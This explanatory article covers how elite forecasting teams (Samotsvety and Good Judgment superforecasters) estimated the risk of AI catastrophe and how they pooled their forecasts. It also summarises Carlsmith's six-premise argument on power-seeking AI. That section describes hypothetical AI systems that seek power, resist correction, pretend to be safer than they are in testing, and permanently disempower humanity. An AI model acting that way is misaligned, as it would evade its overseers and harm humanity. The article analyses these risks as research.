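# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by elite forecasting teams

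## Who are these forecasters, and what were they asked?

Since 2022, small teams of people with strong records at forecasting world events have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as the death of everyone or a permanent loss of human control. The two best-documented estimates differ widely. In September 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety, a private forecasting group, estimated a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend take control from humanity, whether or not people survive. In May 2023, forecasters working with the company Good Judgment Inc. estimated a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

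The two forecasts answer different questions. Their dates are thirty years apart, and a takeover that leaves people alive may or may not be an existential catastrophe. Samotsvety's forecasters also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before anyone built the relevant kind of AI. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but judging how much requires knowing who the forecasters were and exactly what they forecast.

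### Superforecasters and Good Judgment

The word "superforecaster" comes from a competition funded by the US intelligence community. From 2011 to 2015 its research arm, IARPA, ran the ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) programme, in which five university teams competed to find the best way to gather and combine forecasts from crowds. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) is an account by members of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The team gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

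IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being president of Syria at the end of 2016. He was, so the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.16; had he fallen, it would have been 0.36. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (IARPA added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which on a yes-or-no question doubles all of these figures.)

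Most of the volunteers were not specialists. The project recruited 2,200 to 3,900 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among them. The researchers ranked the volunteers by accuracy, called the top 60 superforecasters, and put the best performers together in elite teams after the first year. They selected the top 2% at the end of each year.

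A ranking like this always rewards some luck, and lucky people should fall back towards the average the following year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that superforecasters did not fall back for two years in a row, so the title does reflect skill. But it is skill at questions about pandemics, negotiations, changes of leader and economic shifts, usually answered within twelve months (*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*), and nobody has earned the title with forecasts for years as distant as 2070.

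When the tournaments ended, some of the superforecasters kept working with Good Judgment Inc., which Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes as a company spun off from the project to serve clients. The company still awards the superforecaster title and also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast. Clients pay for a probability, and the company brings together a panel of superforecasters to produce it. The panel for the AI work included superforecasters with and without expertise in AI.

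### Samotsvety

Samotsvety formed more casually. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland began forecasting as a team on INFER, a public platform then called Foretell, and finished first there in 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. Over time they invited others who had very strong records and wrote sensible comments. They found most of these people on Good Judgment Open and a few on INFER and Metaculus, another public forecasting site.

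Some members joined through social connections instead. Lifland, who wrote up the group's AI forecasts, acknowledged that this tilted the membership towards effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Many people in EA give AI risk high priority, so the tilt matters more here than it would for a question about an election. Because of this concern, Lifland calculated a separate result for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining the group.

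Eight of the sixteen people on the group's member list, which has profiles dated 2023 and 2024, hold Good Judgment's title of superforecaster. None of the three founders does. The title is therefore not strictly accurate for the whole group, though people often use it that way, and the group's home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander describing it as a team of some of the best superforecasters in the world. Of the eleven people who made the AI forecasts of September 2022, four are listed with the title. The others had good scores on public platforms, which is much the same kind of evidence, but Good Judgment has not certified it.

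The group had forecast rare disasters before. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety published an estimate by eight forecasters that put the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month at 24 in a million. The members had more preparation for forecasting AI than a typical crowd on a public site. Most had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group went through it section by section in weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI, and Lifland had done research on making AI systems robust to hostile inputs.

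### The Future Fund's questions

The main impulse for these estimates came from the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had AI among its top priorities. In September 2022 it announced prizes for work that would change its mind about AI. Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, argued that the fund's interest in AI depended on very difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not scrutinised enough. He wrote that the subject might be a misguided sideshow or might deserve even more attention than the fund was giving it, and that either discovery would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

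He therefore published three probabilities, and beside each the value that an argument would have to move it to in order to win $500,000.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
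| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Beckstead offered $1.5 million to anyone who could move his probability of the catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%. The probabilities were his own, not necessarily those of his colleagues or the fund's donors. He meant them as betting odds he would consider fair, not as the output of a detailed model.

Beckstead's 15% is the probability of catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070. The probability that both happen is 15% times the chance of AGI by 2070. Beckstead did not give that chance, but it must lie between his 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and his 60% chance by 2100. His overall risk from AGI developed by 2070 is therefore between 3% and 9%.

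AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, but the fund wanted something easier to recognise. Beckstead described a world in which, for any job a person can do, including management, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. By his definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as those programs would. The systems need not replace every worker. Human extinction caused by AI would also count, even without economic growth. AGI in this sense is close to what others call transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

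The FTX Foundation, which included the fund, had already asked Samotsvety about nearly the same propositions. It requested three probabilities: existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, AGI within twenty years, and AGI by 2100. The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) dates the prize announcement to 23 September, two weeks after Samotsvety published its answers, so the foundation consulted forecasters before it made its own views public. Samotsvety's forecasters considered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whereas Beckstead's proposition covered only catastrophes from a loss of control.

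The 25% figure came from a reader's request, not from the foundation's list. Lifland had given his own numbers for AI takeover and for transformative AI by 2100 in a review of the book *What We Owe the Future*, and the reader, Peter Wildeford, asked whether the rest of the group would share theirs.

One of Good Judgment's two roles was to select a panel of superforecasters to check the fund's decisions about prizes. Beckstead conceded that superforecasters had shown they were better only at forecasting shorter-term events, but he wanted them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people" (calibrated meaning that what they call 20% likely happens about a fifth of the time). FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

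The Future Fund had also instigated a review of Carlsmith's report by superforecasters. After the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that employed Carlsmith, took over the funding. It recorded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for forecasts on the report's questions, and on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end humanity or permanently curtail its potential. Neither funder was disinterested, but both were paying for a check on their own beliefs, and the Future Fund had offered the same money for a lower estimate as for a higher one.

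### Extinction, takeover and other outcomes

The simplest outcome in these forecasts is extinction, which means that no humans are left. "Existential catastrophe" is broader. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord and uses the term, loosely, for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. This includes extinction and might include a permanent tyranny. A takeover is defined by who holds power, regardless of how many people die.

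Other exercises defined catastrophe by the number of deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In 2024, Samotsvety used a much lower threshold of more than a million direct deaths in any one year.

Suppose that AI systems take permanent control in 2060 and keep everyone fed and healthy, but give people no say in what happens next. This would be a takeover without extinction, and it would not add to any count of deaths. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the systems do next and on what one values. One might hope that sufficiently intelligent systems converge on good goals, or that the systems themselves would have lives worth living. Carlsmith is sceptical of the first hope and thinks that disempowering humans in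 this way would very likely be a catastrophe. The superforecasters were much less sure. He later said that this part of the disagreement was substantially about ethics, where he saw less reason to defer to them.

Samotsvety's 2024 rule also counts some events as AI catastrophes that every other definition here leaves out. An event would qualify if an AI system invented a biological weapon and a government used it in a war that killed two million people in a year. The other definitions would exclude this event because humanity would recover and no AI system would have seized anything.

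### Carlsmith's six premises

Both teams worked from the same text, a report Carlsmith wrote in 2021 to set out what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI, in steps that a sceptic could attack one at a time. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan as agents, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model covers what they would gain by acquiring power over people and things. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game.

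The premises of the argument are as follows. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true, and the events they describe would all happen by 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
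4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The underlying idea is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well, understands its situation and has a slightly wrong objective has a reason to acquire power and to resist people who try to take it away. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

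Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for what counts as an APS system. He did not require human-level ability in every area, and he accepted that some systems that meet the bar might pose little threat. The main reason to doubt that there will be incentives to build such systems is that collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the same work. He uses "incentive" broadly. For example, if people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables.

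The premise about the difficulty of alignment is the one most easily misread, because it compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. It can be false even if building a safe system is very hard, as long as testing exposes unsafe ones and nobody wants to deploy them. It becomes more plausible if systems can pretend to be safer than they are, or if competition pushes companies to deploy systems they do not fully trust.

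A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but it is still far short of humans losing control. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improves faster than institutions can learn, or if building a system safely is so expensive that careful developers fall behind. The probability a forecaster gives the fifth premise depends largely on how likely they think these two possibilities are.

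Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He warned that the premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and that the product is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he had in mind, since AI systems might seize power without every premise holding. He also left out disasters in which the wrong people control obedient AI systems. Forecasters reviewing his premises therefore could not include the risk of a dictator with obedient AI, but they could have included it, if the dictatorship lasted, in the answer that Samotsvety gave to the FTX Foundation.

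## How does a team turn discussion into one probability?

Both teams began with Carlsmith's report and ended with a single probability. Samotsvety's members discussed the question before forecasting individually, while Good Judgment's superforecasters forecast individually, debated, and then forecast again. The teams also used different formulas to combine their members' forecasts. When forecasts are as far apart as these were, changing the formula alone can move the result by ten percentage points.

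### The two procedures

After the weekly meetings on the report, Lifland sent Samotsvety's members a survey with the two questions on takeover and transformative AI that Wildeford had asked about and the three from the FTX Foundation. Eleven people answered. Lifland thanks ten forecasters by name, so he was apparently the eleventh. For each question, he removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine.

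Lifland published no reasons alongside the numbers because the forecasters did not have time to write them up. He also published no forecasts from before the meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how far the discussion moved people. The only clue is in his book review, where he says he had expected a lot of scepticism when the group discussed Carlsmith's report. Instead, almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland changed his own view somewhat as a result.

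Good Judgment's procedure is better documented. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report, a number Carlsmith confirms in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Each worked alone and wrote a review, and all but one gave a probability for every premise. They completed nearly the same survey as Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, with one new question. Some critics think that multiplying a chain of probabilities biases the answer downwards, because people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, or hesitate to give any premise a number close to 100%. The new question was therefore whether the superforecasters' product differed from the probability they would have given directly.

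Good Judgment then posted all the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other's views and update. People who had not written reviews added forecasts at this stage, though Carlsmith does not say how many. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round of updates. The published result is the median of the last forecast that each person had made by then, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

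Turning the written reviews into numbers took some judgment. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. For another, the original data listed 0.01% on several questions where the superforecaster had written "less than 0.5%" or given no answer, so Carlsmith changed those entries. These corrections affect only the first round.

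The median for existential catastrophe by 2070 rose from 0.3% in that first round to 1% at the end. In the eight months between, new people joined and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the two medians don't show how much of the increase came from discussion.

### The arithmetic

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 25% chance is 0.25/0.75, or odds of 1 to 3. To combine n forecasts by the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability p into odds o, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back:

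oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this method "averaging log odds".

In an invented example, five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 3%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 91.5%. The lowest and highest figures are the real extremes of Samotsvety's forecasts for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Lifland's method drops those two and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.667. Their product is 0.0247, and the cube root of that is 0.291. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.291/1.291, or about 22.6%.

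The table compares this with three other methods. The last column shows what happens if the most sceptical forecaster says 0.01% instead of 3%.

| Method | Lowest forecast 3% | Lowest forecast 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, one forecast trimmed at each end | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds, untrimmed | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 33.9% | 33.3% |

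If the sceptic moves from 3% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, because the probability falls by only about three percentage points. But the odds fall by a factor of about 300, so the untrimmed result drops by more than half. If the sceptic had said zero, the untrimmed result would be zero whatever the other four thought. The median and the trimmed mean stay the same in both cases, because the sceptic's forecast affects them only by being the lowest.

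The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds makes little difference when forecasts are close together and far from 0% and 100%. In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety forecast when AGI would arrive, which they took to mean a system able to pass a Turing test with determined judges. Their forecasts for arrival by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic mean was 31%, and the geometric mean of odds gave 30%. For arrival by 2050, both methods gave 63%.

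In Good Judgment's first round, eighteen superforecasters gave a plain number for the overall risk, ranging from zero (or a figure that rounds to zero) to 15%. The median was about 0.3% and the arithmetic mean about 2.6%. If the zero is taken literally, the geometric mean of odds is also zero, so Good Judgment could not sensibly have used Samotsvety's formula without trimming extreme forecasts.

Trimming made a smaller difference to Samotsvety's headline figure. If the nine middle forecasts combine to 25%, adding back the lowest (3%) and the highest (91.5%) gives about 27%. The result rises because 91.5% is further from the middle, in odds, than 3% is. Trimming one forecast from each end lowers the result whenever the highest forecast is further from the middle than the lowest.

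Whether to trim depends on whether one thinks outliers are mistaken or better informed. Comments on the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* give an example of each. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning and a tenth says one in ten. The tenth person is confused, so trimming helps. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people consider the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here trimming discards the only informed answer. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish these cases, because the numbers are the same in both.

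Good Judgment's superforecasters answered a chain of questions based on Carlsmith's six premises. Multiplying the final medians for the premises gives about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the whole chain was 1%. These figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose there are only two premises, and three forecasters give them 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. The premise medians don't show which probabilities came from the same forecaster, so multiplying them can give a figure that no forecaster holds. Some superforecasters may also have given an overall probability that differed from their own product, a possibility the extra survey question addressed.

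### Should a team average odds or probabilities?

In a footnote to its 2023 update, Samotsvety cites a popular rule among forecasters: "When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds." The support for this rule is partly empirical. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It also did best on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but by a small margin, with a Brier score of 0.130 compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any change of formula, and lowered the score for the geometric mean of odds to 0.116.

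There is also a theoretical argument for taking the geometric mean of the odds. If forecasters agree on how much new evidence should change the odds, they get the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after updating, so the group behaves like one person who updates consistently. Suppose one forecaster says 50% and another 10%, which are odds of 1 and 1/9. The geometric mean is 1/3, or 25%. If both then see evidence that they agree should triple the odds, they move to 75% and 25%, and their pooled forecast becomes 50%. Tripling the old pooled odds, from 1/3 to 1, also gives 50%. With averaged probabilities, the order can change the result. The average starts at 30%, and tripling those odds gives 56%, but averaging the two updated forecasts gives 50%.

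The last argument is that a very low forecast may carry information. If a well-informed person says one in 10,000 when others say one in ten, that person presumably has a reason. Yet the arithmetic mean would be almost the same if they had said one in 1,000.

Among other objections, *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that probabilities pooled by the geometric mean of odds may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. One can rescale the three numbers to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. This matters for catastrophe forecasts, where one might ask about extinction, about takeover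 without extinction, and about neither.

Another objection is that averaging probabilities is exactly right in one common situation, when you think one of the experts is right but don't know which. Suppose two surveyors inspect a house. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which makes the house seem safe to sleep in. But if each surveyor is equally likely to be the competent one, the real risk is about 25%. The same reasoning applies to any decision where the expected loss grows in proportion to the probability. An unreliable source can also distort pooled odds more than an average of probabilities, because odds can shrink by any factor but a probability can't go below zero.

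A commenter answered with a simulation in which evidence about an event arrives gradually and each expert looks at it once, at a random moment. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more weight, and in the simulation this beat averaging probabilities. The post's author accepted that the model was a compelling argument for log odds in that setting.

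Whether to pool odds or average probabilities depends on why the forecasters disagree. Pooling odds makes sense if some of them know more than others about the same thing, while averaging probabilities makes more sense if they hold competing views of the world and one view is roughly right. AI catastrophe looks closer to the second situation. Samotsvety's members read the same report and attended the same meetings, so it seems unlikely that differences in evidence mainly explain the gap between 3% and 91.5%. If that is right, the published figures are probably too low to guide decisions. The plain average of Good Judgment's first-round numbers was about nine times their median. Samotsvety has not published its individual takeover forecasts, but if the middle nine were all below 50%, their plain average must be above 25% unless they were all identical.

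The best evidence on the other side is how pooled odds and medians have performed on resolved questions. Most of those questions close within months, while information is still coming in, as in the simulation. This record is weak evidence about a question on which everyone has the same facts and nobody will know the answer for decades.

### Does talking make forecasts better?

The largest test with real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of three conditions. Some forecast alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, and the rest joined teams of up to 25 who could share news articles, reasons and criticism on a website. In the second year, the researchers kept the solitary and team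 conditions, reduced the maximum team size to 15, and added five elite teams of superforecasters.

The table gives average Brier scores at different points while questions were open. The scores use IARPA's doubled scale, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The forecasters outside the elite teams had no training in probability.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
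|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in an elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Mellers and colleagues found that working in teams improved accuracy in both years. Seeing other people's forecasts helped less, so the teams were doing more than copying each other. People who commented more were somewhat more accurate. The elite teams did best by a wide margin, but the researchers had picked their members for accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teamwork. Some of the ordinary teams' improvement may also have come from extra lessons on how to weigh evidence and criticise constructively, which forecasters working alone did not get.

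The teams' advantage was largest in the last week of a question, when there was plenty of news to share. Their first-week advantage was small in the first year and uneven in the second, when team members with probability training scored 0.40 against 0.42 for people with the same training who worked alone. An AI forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 is more like a first-week forecast, because there is little news to share so far ahead.

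Teams can also talk themselves into a shared mistake. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The difference is modest, roughly that between forecasting 15% throughout and forecasting 19%, and a single question is weak evidence. Still, this question is closer to forecasting AI catastrophe than most in the tournament, because it involved a rare and violent event after a long quiet period.

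These scores measure individual accuracy. They do not show whether a team's combined forecast beats that of the same number of people who never met, because averaging partly cancels out a crowd's independent mistakes. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a figure of about 10% for the margin by which teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd.

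A different kind of experiment separates the two effects more cleanly. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. Everyone had 20 seconds to write down each answer. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

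Individuals' errors fell by 31% after discussion. A second attempt alone could not explain the gain, since averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the plain average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than that of ten people's. The advantage appeared when three groups' answers were averaged. The average of four group answers had an error 49.2% smaller than the average of 1,400 individual first answers.

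Navajas and colleagues explain that this happened because discussion brought people within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Each group therefore made its own mistake, and averaging over several groups cancelled many of those mistakes. Taking the same number of revised answers from people in different groups, instead of from whole groups, cut the error by 26%. The average answer of five people who had each talked in a different group was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium.

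The questions had known answers and the groups talked for a minute, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to AI catastrophe, but the pattern might. In the auditorium, one group did no better than five people who had never spoken, and Samotsvety's forecast also comes from one group.

In a follow-up laboratory experiment with 100 people, Navajas and colleagues asked participants how they had reached agreement. Participants pointed to sharing arguments and reasoning together much more than to averaging their estimates. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford cites an October 2025 preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues whose title, "Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds," attributes the gains from discussion to breaking a problem into parts. Both AI teams could use Carlsmith's six premises to do this, but if the premises divide the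 problem badly, everyone who uses them will share the error.

### Why eleven forecasters are not eleven opinions

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that it relies on diversity and independence, and that discussion tends to reduce both. If one team member makes a persuasive but wrong argument, several forecasts shift in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't remove the shared error.

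Statistics offers a simple way to see how much this costs. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With eleven people and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 3.7. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.8, and even a thousand forecasters would not count for more than two. Nobody knows the right value of r for Samotsvety, because measuring errors requires knowing the answer. Some correlation is almost certain, since the members had read the same report, discussed it together and in some cases joined through the same social circles.

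Forecasters can share a bias even when their estimates differ widely. The eleven estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the group did not herd towards a consensus. But if all eleven forecasters relied on an argument that overstates the risk, each estimate could be too high by a similar factor and the range would be just as wide. The choice of who takes part can have the same effect. Samotsvety acknowledged in 2023 that members who find AI important may have been more likely to join the exercise, although it added that nearly the same people had taken part in both rounds.

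Shared information also affects whether a team should push its pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremising. The Good Judgment Project's best formula did this, because separate pieces of evidence should add up. Suppose two people both start at 50%, find different evidence against an event, and each move to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would go down to 10%. If both people had seen the same evidence, their combined forecast would stay at 25%.

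The forecasters' starting point matters as much as the overlap in their evidence. In another case from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two people start at 10% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%. Combining their evidence gives 50%. So two forecasts of 25% can justify a conclusion of 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on where the forecasters began and how much of their evidence they share. For AI catastrophe there is no agreed starting point, and after weeks of discussion team members share much of their evidence. Neither Lifland's formula nor Good Judgment's median uses extremising, which seems right for teams that have talked this much.

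The auditorium experiment suggests that it would be better to divide a larger group of forecasters into several teams that never meet, then combine the teams' results. Samotsvety and Good Judgment are close to being two such teams, although both read the same report. But directly averaging their 25% and 1% would not give a meaningful probability, because the teams answered different questions.

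## What did Samotsvety estimate in 2022?

The 25% was one of five forecasts that Samotsvety published in September 2022. The table also includes Lifland's result for the five members who were not highly engaged in EA when they joined.

| Question | All eleven | The five less engaged in EA | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
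| TAI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

Most of the five had hardly engaged with EA. One shared its outlook but took no part in the movement, and several became more involved after joining Samotsvety. If Lifland also dropped the highest and lowest forecasts here, each figure in the third column combines only three people's forecasts.

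The five were slightly more confident than the full group that TAI would arrive this century, so their lower figure for takeover comes from a milder view of what TAI would do. Comparing their 14% with the group's 25% understates how far they differed from the other six, because the group of eleven includes the five. If trimming made little difference to the five, the forecasts of the other six combine to about 42%. EA may have shaped those six people's views, or it may attract people who already worry about AI.

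### What the conditions do

The takeover question is conditional on no catastrophe happening before anyone builds an APS system. Without that condition, someone who expected a nuclear war to wreck civilisation in 2040 would have to lower their forecast for takeover, and the answer would mix two dangers. The condition makes the answer slightly higher than the unconditional probability of a takeover. The TAI question has a similar condition.

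The two questions about when AGI will arrive have no such condition, so a war that permanently ended AI research would count as AGI not arriving. This allows a rough estimate of how likely the group thought such disasters were. If AGI and TAI mean the same thing, the 73% for AGI should equal the 81% for TAI multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe comes first. That chance is therefore about 90%, and the chance of a catastrophe about 10%. The answers of the five, 77% and 86%, also imply about 10%. On this estimate, the group's unconditional probability of a takeover by 2100 is between 22% and 23%.

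But some forecasters may have used "TAI" and "AGI" to mean different things. One gave TAI by 2100 a 99.5% chance, yet nobody gave AGI by 2100 more than 80%. Perhaps that forecaster saw about a one-in-five chance of an earlier catastrophe, or thought that AI could transform the world without meeting the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI.

At least one of the eleven worried about other disasters. Jared Leibowich, also a Good Judgment superforecaster, later discussed his forecast for one AGI scenario on the EA Forum, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that his main reason for not giving a higher forecast was a "sizable risk" of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AGI happening first. The condition in the takeover question removes this reason for a low answer.

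The 38%, like Beckstead's 15%, is conditional on AGI being developed by 2070. The survey had no question about how likely that is, but the probability should lie between the group's 32% for AGI within the next 20 years and its 73% for AGI by 2100. Multiplying these by 38% puts the group's overall risk from AGI developed by 2070 between 12% and 28%.

Beckstead would have paid $500,000 for an argument that persuaded him to raise his own estimate to 35%. The group's estimate was higher than that, at 38%, although it covered more kinds of disaster than his question did. He also thought AGI was less likely than the group did, both within about 20 years and by 2100.

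### Takeover and other catastrophes from AI

Lifland explained in a footnote that the 38% includes any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while the 25% includes only misaligned takeovers. A lasting dictatorship with obedient AI, or a war with AI-designed weapons that permanently ended civilisation, could therefore count towards the 38% but not the 25%. Lifland put most of his probability on misaligned takeover, but he considered the other possibilities likely enough to matter and guessed that several other members did too.

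One can check whether the two answers fit together. If a takeover requires TAI, then the chance of takeover given TAI is the chance of takeover divided by the chance of TAI:

25% / 81% ≈ 31%

This is seven percentage points below the 38%. For the five forecasters less engaged in EA, the same division (14% / 86%) gives about 16%, also seven points below their answer of 23%. A broader question should get a higher probability, so the gaps are at least in the right direction.

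The questions also differ in their dates, so the seven-point gap does not measure the risk from tyranny, war and other misuse alone. The takeover must happen by 2100, but the existential catastrophe has no deadline. If AGI arrived in 2065 and led to disaster in 2110, that would count towards the 38% only. If TAI arrived in 2098, a takeover would have to happen within two years to count. Early AGI might also be more dangerous than late AGI, since people would have had less time to learn how to control it.

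The FTX Foundation's definition of AGI also pushes the 38% up. The definition includes any AI that causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, so the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070 covers every world in which AI has destroyed humanity's future by then.

However, a takeover that leaves humanity with a good future counts toward the 25% but isn't an existential catastrophe. Forecasters who thought such an outcome likely would have had a reason to give a lower answer to the broader question.

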